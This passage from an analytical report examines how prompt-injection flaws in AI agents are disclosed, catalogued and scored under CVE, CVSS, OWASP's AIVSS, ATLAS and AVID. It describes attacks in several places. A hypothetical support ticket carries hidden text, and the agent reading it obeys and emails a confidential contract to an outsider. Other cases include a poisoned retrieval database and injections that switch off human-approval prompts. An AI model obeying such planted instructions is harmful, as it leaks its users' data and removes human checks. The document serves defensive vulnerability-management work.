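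Shifat and colleagues' figures also allow an estimate of how often CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, is missing. CWE-1427 was not among the ten most common labels in the 295 advisories, and the tenth occurred 11 times, so CWE-1427 occurred at most 11 times. If prompt injection was as common in all 260 relevant advisories as in the sample, it was involved in about 47. On that estimate, at least three quarters of the advisories that involved prompt injection lacked the label. The sample is small and the OWASP labels involve judgement, but the gap is too large for those uncertainties to explain easily.

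The other labels aren't necessarily mistakes. An advisory for spacy-llm, a package that let an attacker run code through a prompt template, was labeled as code injection, which Shifat and colleagues consider correct. But they find no structured field to record that the attack passed through prompts and a model's output. That information could help a company that couldn't upgrade at once. If it knew that web content could trigger the flaw, it might disconnect the affected agent from the web.

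The finding that ordinary flaws dominate is also weak evidence about the main dangers of language models, because GitHub's advisories describe defects in packages that a maintainer can correct. A model's general tendency to obey documents would rarely lead to an advisory. None of the sampled advisories concerned misinformation or system prompt leaks, and Shifat and colleagues think this may reflect what people report.

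### What never reaches a database

Many flaws have no record because the person who found them had nowhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies receive such reports. They identified 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories by the market-research firm Gartner. They then searched for each company's disclosure policy or bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They found policies for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reports.

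Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies declared each type of problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

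Although 71% of mentions of prompt injection favoured accepting reports of it, that percentage leaves out the companies that didn't mention it. At most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, explicitly invited such reports. Others might accept a report of stolen data regardless of whether a prompt injection had caused the theft. Acceptance may also have increased since the study's data ended in August 2025, because companies were revising their policies quickly. At least 20 made changes relating to AI in 2024, and 13 of them added AI vulnerabilities to what they would accept.

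The companies' reasons for excluding problems don't all apply to hidden instructions. Google, for example, excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense when the attacker and the user are the same person, but in shadow prompting the user is the victim. Seven companies excluded behaviour they regarded as expected of a model, and five excluded results that couldn't be reproduced reliably. These objections are harder to answer, since a hidden instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". The CVE rules don't require a fix, but a company can still decline to investigate such a report or pay for it.

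A flaw that falls outside a company's disclosure policy can still get a CVE record. The researcher can publish the finding and ask another CNA for an ID, as long as the flaw meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability. But this takes persistence, and a researcher who gets neither payment nor a reply has less reason to continue.

In a case that Piao and colleagues cite, Boucher and other researchers told several commercial providers that a single change to a text's encoding, imperceptible to a reader, could interfere with their language-processing models. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not introduce a fix at the time. Like shadow prompting, the attack exploited the difference between what a person sees and what a model receives, but it was not shadow prompting because it disrupted the model without giving it an instruction. A vendor that ignores such a report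 has not formally refused it, but leaves the same gap in the databases as one that rejects it.

Other cases go unrecorded even when everyone behaves reasonably. A company that fixes a flaw in an assistant built for its own staff has no customers to warn. The phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed was a real attack, but on its own it doesn't identify a defective product. Reports of such campaigns would be a better guide than CVE to how often criminals use hidden instructions.

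### The NVD's decision to analyse fewer records

A published CVE record may still lack information that defenders need. NIST, which runs the NVD, previously aimed to analyse every record and add such details. On 15 April 2026, it announced that it would do this only for records that met certain criteria (NIST, 2026). The NVD still lists the others, but labels them "lowest priority", and NIST has no immediate plan to analyse them.

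According to ITPro, NIST gives priority to analyzing a flaw if it is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, affects software that the federal government uses, or affects software that a US executive order defines as critical. Anyone can request analysis of other records by email, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

The volume of CVE records outgrew NIST's capacity to analyse them. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) published about 48,000. NIST had also been accumulating a backlog since early 2024, and it moved the unanalysed records that had entered the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)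 reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

Forecasts of new vulnerability records for 2026 rose during the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a February forecast of 50,000 and an April forecast of about 70,000. By 18 September the count had passed 67,000, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) gives a projection of about 96,000 for the full year.

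NIST's criteria probably exclude many records under CWE-1427. LangAlpha, Vibe-Trading and MoviePilot are open-source projects that a federal agency may well not use, and CISA has not recorded active exploitation of the first two. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot would be more likely to get priority. Small, experimental agents, some of which run commands without any approval step, could therefore receive the least analysis.

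The practical loss is limited because CNAs often supply the details themselves. VulnCheck's records for LangAlpha and Vibe-Trading already contained a weakness label, two severity scores and the affected versions, and CISA added its assessment of each flaw. But CNAs' records no longer routinely get a second opinion. NIST no longer normally calculates its own severity score when the CNA has provided one, and NVD staff are now less likely to notice a doubtful label, such as the one Johnson Controls seems to have chosen.

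### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Most of this growth has little to do with prompt injection. AI models have become good at finding ordinary flaws in software such as operating systems and web servers, and each of those flaws may need a CVE record. A headline about "AI vulnerabilities" can refer to prompt injection flaws, such as the one in Context7, or to bugs that a model finds in software such as the Linux kernel, although the two have almost nothing in common.

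Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, its family of models with the strongest cybersecurity skills. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own, from a survey of some of the partners. It is about twice the number of CVE records that all CVE Numbering Authorities published in the first eight and a half months of the year, so a large share of these flaws can't have had records by then. Some may never need them, because AI tools also find flaws in code that a company hasn't yet released.

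The CVE Program's online forum on 30 July was about this second kind of vulnerability. According to the program's notes, some participants were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates or false alarms, and the incorrect reports, which used to be obvious nonsense, were now long and well written. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it could be unclear which CNA was responsible.

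Prompt attacks were a minor topic at the forum, but Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys made a request that would help with them. He argued that CVE information should better represent how several vulnerabilities combine into one attack. He was talking about vulnerabilities in general, but attacks that use hidden instructions often need such a combination, as IdentityMesh did across three companies' products.

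Around the same time, the CVE Program started a six-month trial in which AI developers assign IDs to flaws that their models find. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary CNA status for the trial. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a person to validate each finding and the developer to supply reproducible evidence and a complete weakness label. The AI developer may not assign an ID if the maker of the affected product is itself a CNA. Otherwise, the developer must contact the maker and can publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

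The trial therefore gives OpenAI and Anthropic more responsibility for flaws in other people's software, but it doesn't change how either company treats hidden instructions that work on its own models. One condition could limit records for agents made by others. The AI developer should not assign an ID if an attack needs a set-up that is unsupported or has little relevance to real use. This condition seems sensible for obscure server configurations, but with agents it could lead to arguments over whether people actually switch off the approval step before letting an agent read web pages.

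The volume of ordinary flaws still affects hidden-instruction reports, because the same people process both. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August, and that GitHub had already published more than 7,000 CVE IDs in 2026. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said the CVE Program would "find a way to scale", but Katie Noble of Intel, a member of its Board, said she didn't think it could keep up. When hundreds of clearer cases are waiting, a CNA can easily postpone a report of a skewed summary, because it would first have to decide whether there is any security impact.

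Many participants in the July forum expected to use AI to sort AI-generated reports. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misclassify findings and that attackers can manipulate the models. Vulnerability reports come from strangers, as did the bug report that carried a hidden comment for the agent on Google's Gemini project. An attacker could use the same technique to have a genuine report dismissed as a duplicate, and a CNA that let a model close reports without human review might never find out.

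## Recording versions, severity and fixes when behaviour varies

A company that finds a CVE record for software it uses needs to know whether its version has the flaw, whether an update will remove it, and how urgently to act. GitLab's record for CVE-2026-96893, the flaw that let a logged-in user insert content into an AI agent's instructions, includes all of this information, with a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. GitLab could be this exact because the flaw was in its own code. Version ranges, fixes and severity scores are harder to state when the outcome depends on how a model responds.

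### Which versions have the flaw

A scanner can match an installed program to a range of affected versions only if it can put version numbers in order. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a "versioning gap" in AI software. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on a company's own machines, uses build numbers such as b7824. Other projects release development snapshots with names like 2.3.dev, or a "latest" tag that keeps moving to newer code. A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers may stop with an error, or wrongly report a program as safe or vulnerable.

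Yang and colleagues at Tencent built a scanner that converts irregular version labels into a form it can compare. That helps with build numbers, but a "latest" tag is harder to handle because someone has to find out which code it pointed to on the day of installation.

The version of a hosted model is even harder to record, because the provider can replace the model without notice, sometimes under the same name. Some providers offer dated versions, but the date identifies only the model, and the provider may also change the filters or the system prompt around it. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that a hosted assistant obeys hidden text in PDFs, and the provider changes the model on Thursday. A record that listed the service "as of Monday" would be accurate, but customers would have to repeat the test to learn whether the problem remained.

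The same model can behave differently depending on the rest of the system. One company's system prompt may tell the office assistant to ignore instructions in documents, while another's may not. A third company may have connected the assistant to email. Three models, four system prompts and five sets of tools make 60 combinations to test. Stored memory adds many more, because it differs between users and changes as they talk to the assistant.

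The CVE format has a field that can combine products with "and" and "or", so a record could in principle list an application together with a particular model. But a company's system prompt and an employee's stored memory have no product name or version number. A CNA could describe them in the record's free text, which a scanner can't check.

CNAs usually avoid the problem by listing only the application. The record for MoviePilot, for example, names no model. This makes sense because MoviePilot's own code created the route from a web page to the command line. But two people running the same version could face very different risks if one had connected it to a model that usually rejects such instructions.

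### When a flaw counts as fixed

Removing a flaw is different from making an attack succeed less often. CVE-2026-78379 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools allowed a crafted prompt to switch off the request for human consent. If the corrected code rejects that setting whenever it comes from the model, no prompt can switch off the request this way. The developer can confirm this without using a model, by writing a test that makes the forbidden request directly. If the code rejects the request in the test, it will also reject it from a model that an attacker has fully deceived.

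A provider that retrains a model to resist hidden instructions can't run an equivalent test. It can only try attacks and count how many succeed. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe jailbreak resistance as a statistical question of how often, and under which transformations, a model misbehaves. If retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, users are much safer, but a record that listed the flaw as "fixed" would mislead them.

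Small retests are especially misleading. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and after an update the provider tries it 20 times without success. If the update had done nothing, 20 failures in a row would still happen 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The provider would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, it would have shown only that the rate had probably fallen, not that it had reached zero.

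If all *n* independent attempts in a test fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. It applies only to the attacks tested. A provider might train a model to reject one sentence but leave it open to a paraphrase, so the testers should include people who know how the defence works and are trying to get around it.

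Records could use different words for these situations:

| Status | What has changed | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ordinary code now blocks the harmful action | Tests that request the action directly, and a search for other routes to it |
| Mitigated | The model or a filter resists the attack more often | Success rates before and after, the number of attempts, the full set-up, and new attacks designed to evade the defence |
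| No longer reproducible | The attack has stopped working for an unknown reason | The date and set-up of the failed retest |

"Fixed" should also refer to a particular harm, since a rule that closes a data leak may do nothing about skewed summaries.

### How CVSS calculates a severity score

CVSS 3.1 turns eight choices about a flaw into a number. A short code called a vector records the choices, so that `AV:N`, for example, means that the attack vector is the network. The vector for CVE-2026-96893 records these eight:

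| Metric | GitLab's choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can work remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | Another person must do something | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | The harm stays within one security authority | Selects the formula |
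| Confidentiality (C) | High | Serious exposure of data | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | Serious tampering | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | None | No loss of service | 0 |

For flaws with unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this formula:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

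If the impact is zero, the score is zero. With GitLab's values, the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1] = 5.18

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07

Base score = 5.18 + 2.07 = 7.25, which rounds up to 7.3

Of the eight metrics, attack complexity is the closest to a probability of success, but it has only two values. If GitLab had chosen "high", the weight would have been 0.44 instead of 0.77, and the score would have dropped from the High band to 6.4, which is Medium. An analyst who knew that an injection worked 5% of the time might well choose the same value as one who knew that it worked 60% of the time.

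CVSS 3.1 also has an optional temporal score, which multiplies the base score by factors for the maturity of the available exploit code, the state of any fix and confidence in the report. It doesn't include a measured success rate either.

This omission follows from the purpose of the base score. The specification *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, states that base metrics represent characteristics that are "constant over time and across user environments". But a model's tendency to obey a hidden instruction can change with the next update or a different system prompt. An archived *User Guide* to CVSS 3.1 adds that analysts should assume an attacker with advanced knowledge of the target, including its default defences. This suggests scoring a prompt injection by the best attack a well-informed person could write rather than the average attempt, in which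 case an attack's success rate in a public competition would be a poor guide to its score.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who sends 50 emails with hidden instructions has this chance:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.077 = 92%

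Attempts are independent only if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the others. Identical emails to the same assistant may not meet that condition. Suppose a particular email always works on 5% of companies' assistants and never works on the rest. An attacker who picks a company at random then has a 5% chance of success, whether they send one copy or 50. Sending 50 copies produces 2.5 successes on average, the same as 50 independent attempts with a 5% chance each. But the independent attempts almost always produce at least one success, while the identical emails usually produce none and occasionally produce 50.

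Attackers can also rewrite emails that fail, which may raise their chances above 92%. If the company notices the campaign and blocks the sender after ten emails, the chance falls to 40%, even with independent attempts. A useful severity estimate would therefore need the success rate for one attempt, the number of attempts an attacker can realistically make, and some evidence of whether the results are linked.

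In CVSS 4.0, attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs, according to the definition reproduced in a software library's documentation (docs.rs, *attack_complexity.rs*). This is reasonable because a computer can often repeat a failed attack with almost no effort. But it also means that an injection that needs one email can get the same score as one that needs 500, even if a company would probably notice the 500.

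CVSS 4.0 has an optional field, "Automatable", that records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) classes it as supplemental, so it adds information without changing the score. In the records GCVE reproduces, Amazon left the field undefined for Strands Agents Tools, and VulnCheck did the same for MoviePilot. In separate assessments, CISA marked the GitLab and Strands flaws as not automatable but gave no reasons.

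### How definitions change a score

Amazon scored CVE-2026-78379 at 8.1 (High) under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0. Both vectors describe an attacker who needs no account or help from a user and can seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scores differ because the two versions treat the difficulty of the attack differently.

CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* collects the successive definitions of this CVSS metric, which had three levels in version 2 and describes conditions beyond the attacker's control in version 3. *cvss course*, a set of notes on version 3, gives the example of an attacker who must repeatedly exploit a flaw to win a race condition, where success depends on the timing of two operations. Sysdig explains that version 4.0 splits this idea between attack complexity, which now covers the steps needed to get past security measures, and a new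 metric, attack requirements, which covers the conditions in which the vulnerable system must be running.

Amazon rated attack complexity as high under CVSS 3.1. Under CVSS 4.0, it rated complexity as low but marked attack requirements as present. The record doesn't identify the required condition, which may have been that the agent needed both tools used in the attack.

| Version | How Amazon recorded the difficulty | Score | Score without that difficulty |
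|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | High attack complexity | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| CVSS 4.0 | Attack requirements present | 9.2 | 9.3 |

With low attack complexity, the flaw would score 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1. In one of its worked examples, OWASP gives a score of 9.3 to a version 4.0 vector that differs from the flaw's only in having low complexity. Rating the complexity as high lowers the score by 1.7 points under version 3.1, to 8.1, but by only 0.1 under version 4.0, to 9.2. A company that ranks its vulnerabilities by score could therefore move this flaw up or down its list just by switching versions.

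Amazon could reasonably have scored its vulnerability differently. The MoviePilot vulnerability also depends on a model following an attacker's text, yet VulnCheck listed low attack complexity and no attack requirements. VulnCheck did list some required user action, and scored the vulnerability 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. Neither CNA stated in its record whether it had considered how often the model would follow such text.

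In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025), an analyst reviewing another supplier's score changed one flaw's complexity from high to low after finding no race condition, no need for installation-specific secrets, and no need to intercept traffic. For CVE-2024-36304, NIST raised the complexity from low to high because it had identified a race condition. An unpredictable model was not a reason for either change. An analyst applying the same test to a hidden instruction would probably choose low complexity, even if the attack rarely worked.

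### Where CVSS fits language models badly

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried to score a whole system with CVSS 3.1. Their example is an AI assistant for patients and clinicians that can consult health records and outside tools. They drew a tree of the steps an attacker could take towards each of three goals: manipulating medical guidance, leaking health records or blocking access to them. They then took exploitability values for each step from CVE records of similar flaws.

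In the prompt-injection path, an attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model and then write a prompt that works. For the first stage, the method uses the easiest of several ways to gain control, malware on a user's computer, which has an exploitability of 3.89. The injection also has an exploitability of 3.89. Since the attacker must complete both stages, the path's exploitability is the lower of the two values, which are equal here. Adding an impact of 3.60 for harm to integrity gives 7.5.

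Many other paths also scored about 7.5, including errors in how the software assigns tasks and the theft of a model through repeated queries. These problems have different causes and need different remedies. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering partly to their own choices to concentrate on network attacks and to give each goal only one kind of serious harm. The formula gives 7.5 to any path that is easy in all four exploitability metrics and has one high impact. By itself, the clustering is therefore weak evidence against CVSS, although they also cite earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 scores varied too little across individual attacks on language models.

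More seriously, CVSS 3.1 has no metric for some harms. An attacker can run up the owner's bill by flooding a model with expensive requests, or trap an agent in a loop of calls to its own tools. CVSS 3.1 can record a loss of service but cannot directly record the cost or the loop, so Nagaraja and Bahsi used approximate values. They expect CVSS 4.0 to suit these systems better but leave that comparison to future work.

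They also treat defences as changes to the vector. Measures such as converting unusual characters to a standard form, or keeping instructions and data in separate fields, raise attack complexity from low to high. This reduces exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22, which would lower the overall score from 7.5 to 5.9. They assume this change to the vector rather than measuring it. Filters that stop 50% and 99% of injections would both move the metric from low to high, so the method can't help a buyer choose between them.

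The severity rating can also change with the scoring method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems, scores them with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general Risk Rating method. One attack is Medium under CVSS (4.3 out of 10) but Low under the Risk Rating. Unlike CVSS, the Risk Rating includes the attacker's skill as a factor. *LLM in the Middle* suggests that skill may matter less now that exploits and language models are widely available, and that the resources an attack requires may be more important. Success rates affect those resources, because an attack that rarely succeeds takes more attempts.

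### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for what an agent can do. The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). This version requires a CVSS 4.0 base score. The GitLab flaw has only a version 3.1 score, so someone would have to rescore it before applying AIVSS.

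The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- its freedom to act without human approval
- the power of its tools
- how far natural language controls it
- its use of information about its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies for the same input
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- its memory between sessions
- its ability to change identity or permissions
- its interaction with other agents
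- its ability to modify itself

Two more inputs apply to the flaw and its defences. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The formula is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

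AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database from which a public relations agent retrieves information, and the agent leaks internal data. The CVSS score is only 5.8, partly because the attacker needs high privileges. The ten factors add up to 7.5, with full marks for memory, autonomy and several others. OWASP assumes that a demonstration exists and that defences are weak:

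Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

The higher score is justified because an agent, unlike an ordinary database, may act on the poisoned text repeatedly without anyone checking. OWASP also concludes that if most of the score comes from the agent's abilities, the company should restrict the agent's tools, autonomy or memory instead of relying on a patch for the original flaw.

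OWASP writes that unpredictable agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula still doesn't include a success rate or any other probability. Instead, the factor for varied behaviour raises the score as the agent becomes less predictable. In the example above, an agent that obeyed the poisoned text every time could therefore score 0.4 points lower than one that obeyed it occasionally.

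OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so the result can fall below that floor. With strong defences, no flaw can score more than 6.7, which is Medium. The poisoned database would score 5.9, almost the same as its CVSS score before any adjustment.

Without mitigation, AIVSS scores cluster near the top of the scale. The first seven of OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores are all between 8.9 and 10.0, and six of the seven are Critical. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a company with all seven problems would learn little about which of the six Critical ones to address first.

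The examples show how to calculate a score but do not test whether a higher score predicts more harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional, says it came from "framework design consensus", and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. NIST (2022) notes that CVSS has also had no ground truth for its measurements, so its maintainers rely on expert opinion, but NIST did test whether the CVSS equations represent that opinion. Until AIVSS has comparable evidence, its list of factors is more useful than its final number, because assessors can use the list to consider what the agent can reach and who checks its actions.

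### Race conditions already get CVE IDs

A supporter of CVE could reply that software flaws have never had to work every time to get an ID. Dirty COW, a race condition in the Linux kernel that let attackers gain higher privileges, has the ID CVE-2016-5195, though an attacker exploiting a race condition may fail many times before the timing is right. Checkmarx describes another race condition, in a server's signal handler, that scored 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.0. Amazon's flaw has the same scores for the same reason, which is that version 4.0 lists an attack requirement for both flaws instead of high attack complexity.

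This is a good reason not to refuse an ID just because an injection sometimes fails. It also shows that CNAs can score an unreliable attack without knowing its exact success rate. The comparison works well for flaws in applications, such as MoviePilot's route from web pages to the command line. The model's response is uncertain, like the timing in a race condition, but the developer can identify the faulty code and list the versions that contain it.

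The comparison with race conditions is weaker when the only flaw is a model's tendency to obey. A programmer can fix a race condition by making one operation wait for the other, and can then show from the code that the dangerous timing is impossible. Only the old versions are vulnerable, even if the attack rarely worked on them. A provider that retrains a model can usually report only that the attack succeeds less often, and has to measure the success rate again whenever the model changes.

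## Proposed taxonomies and identifier schemes for AI systems

Suppose a customer sends a support ticket to a small company. The ticket contains a visible complaint and, below it, white text instructing any AI agent to find the company's latest contract and email it to an outside address. A support worker asks the company's agent to draft a reply. The agent reads the ticket, emails the contract to that address, and writes a polite answer to the complaint. The agent is a commercial product that runs on another firm's model. The company itself connected the agent to email and the file store and turned off its requests for human approval.

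At least ten schemes besides CVE could describe part of this event. They differ mainly in whether an entry stands for a kind of attack, a flaw in a particular system, an event, or the way one company has set up its agents.

### Kinds of attack and risk

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), published in 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI. It separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chatbots. It classifies attacks by when they occur in a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, the ticket is an indirect prompt injection with a privacy goal. The attacker's capability is control over a resource that the model will read, which the customer had because anyone can submit a ticket.

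NIST offers these terms as a common language, so the taxonomy has no form to fill in and no public list of cases. People use it to sort their own data, as Maugeri did with CVE records. Two analysts using it should describe the ticket the same way, but their descriptions won't identify the product or show who can fix it.

MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that also maintains CWE, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour in ordinary computer networks. Both group techniques by the purpose they serve in an attack. An analyst would need several ATLAS techniques for the ticket, including indirect prompt injection, hiding the prompt, and sending data out through the agent's tools. Like the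 promptware kill chain, this breakdown shows a defender several places to stop the attack.

ATLAS also publishes case studies, which can name products and dates. A table in the 2026 revision of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists 31 of them as of July 2026. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of CVE records published each year, but other schemes also refer to ATLAS techniques, so its vocabulary is used beyond its own case studies.

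OWASP's lists describe risks to an application, so they include failures that need no attacker. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications to 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. The remaining seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the vector stores that systems search for relevant text, and careless handling of a model's output.

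The ticket attack fits the top three categories because the agent obeyed an injected instruction, disclosed a confidential file, and had more power than it needed to draft a reply. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that "hidden context exposure" is a new name for system prompt leakage, broadened to cover any background context that an attacker can read back. The ticket attack does not fit that category, because the attacker supplied the hidden text rather than reading it.

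An entry's number in the list is its rank, so it can change between editions. Excessive agency was LLM06 in the 2025 edition and is now third. A company that labels problems with these codes therefore also has to record the edition's year.

A problem can rank high on OWASP's list without being common. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledged that it would not make the top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the order. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but missing labels and reporting channels would also produce a low count. The list is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, and it is in demand. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads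 in the first 48 hours.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for agents after review by a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Its categories include hijacking an agent's goals and misusing its tools, both of which apply to the ticket. According to the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to or embed OWASP's work on agentic threats. That claim concerns an earlier guide, so it isn't evidence that either company uses the new list.

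### Flaws in particular systems

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to CVE because its entries concern named systems. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, maintains it. Unlike ATLAS, AVID includes unintentional failures as well as attacks. Its original taxonomy has three domains (security, ethics and performance) and six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the full matrix, which has no category for prompt injection. An analyst would have to put the ticket under a category such as "information leak".

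AVID keeps two kinds of record. A report describes one occurrence of a failure, and a vulnerability entry can gather several reports about the same underlying problem. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced a rebuilt database that covers general-purpose models, the tools for building with them, and agents. The update added 277 reports but no vulnerability entries. Majumdar explained that all new submissions will remain reports for now because people in the field have not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

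The ticket could be filed as an AVID report immediately. AVID sorts reports into four types by the strength of the evidence, and a single example would count as an "Issue". If the company replayed the ticket 300 times and the agent sent the contract 40 times, the result would be a "Measurement". If that rate crossed a set threshold, it would be a "Detection". AVID reports can therefore include the success rate, which CVSS leaves out.

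AVID had more than 1,500 entries by July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues' table. Krawczyk and colleagues, describing the site before its rebuild, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. Much of the growth comes from importing existing CVE records and the output of automated tests. These imports make AVID more useful to search, but the total isn't a count of newly discovered flaws.

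Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a new database, with "AI-CVE" identifiers and its own numbering authorities. Each record would have 15 fields:

- identifier, description, references, report date and reporter
- model details, affected products, vendor and current status
- weakness type, root cause and exploitability
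- impact, severity score and mitigation

An accompanying "AI bill of materials" would list the model's components, training data and intended uses. It has fields for settings and energy consumption but none for the tools an agent can call, and that information would be essential in the ticket case.

The weakness type would come from an AI-specific version of CWE with four main classes: poor input validation, poor data filtering, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and inadequate privacy protection. These classes suit attacks on image classifiers and training data better than they suit prompt injection. The ticket would probably count as poor validation or filtering, but CWE-1427 describes the problem more precisely.

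Fazelnia and colleagues' example record shows how difficult such records are to write. It describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. The record combines Google and Amazon services under one identifier, names Facebook as the model's creator, and gives the version as "2017". It also assigns a severity of 9.0 out of 10, although the paper treats how to score AI flaws as an unsolved problem. A customer could not tell from this record whether the service they use today has the flaw. There is no clear sign that anyone operates the database.

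*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes including problems unrelated to security, such as bias. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The vendor would have to publish that intent and scope in a model card, a document that explains a system's purpose and known limits.

Someone reporting the ticket would submit its text as a sample, along with the email that the agent should not have sent. The vendor would first check whether the sample produces that output, then whether the output contradicts the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the submitter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential evidence from the vendor. Once the vendor or the panel accepted that there was a flaw, the system would keep the sample and test later versions of the model against it,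 which would help customers of hosted models.

This process would settle some cases that the CVE rules leave open, such as the skewed summary, because every vendor would have to state what it promises. If a vendor promised in the card that summaries follow only the user's request, a skewed summary would be a flaw even if nobody lost any data.

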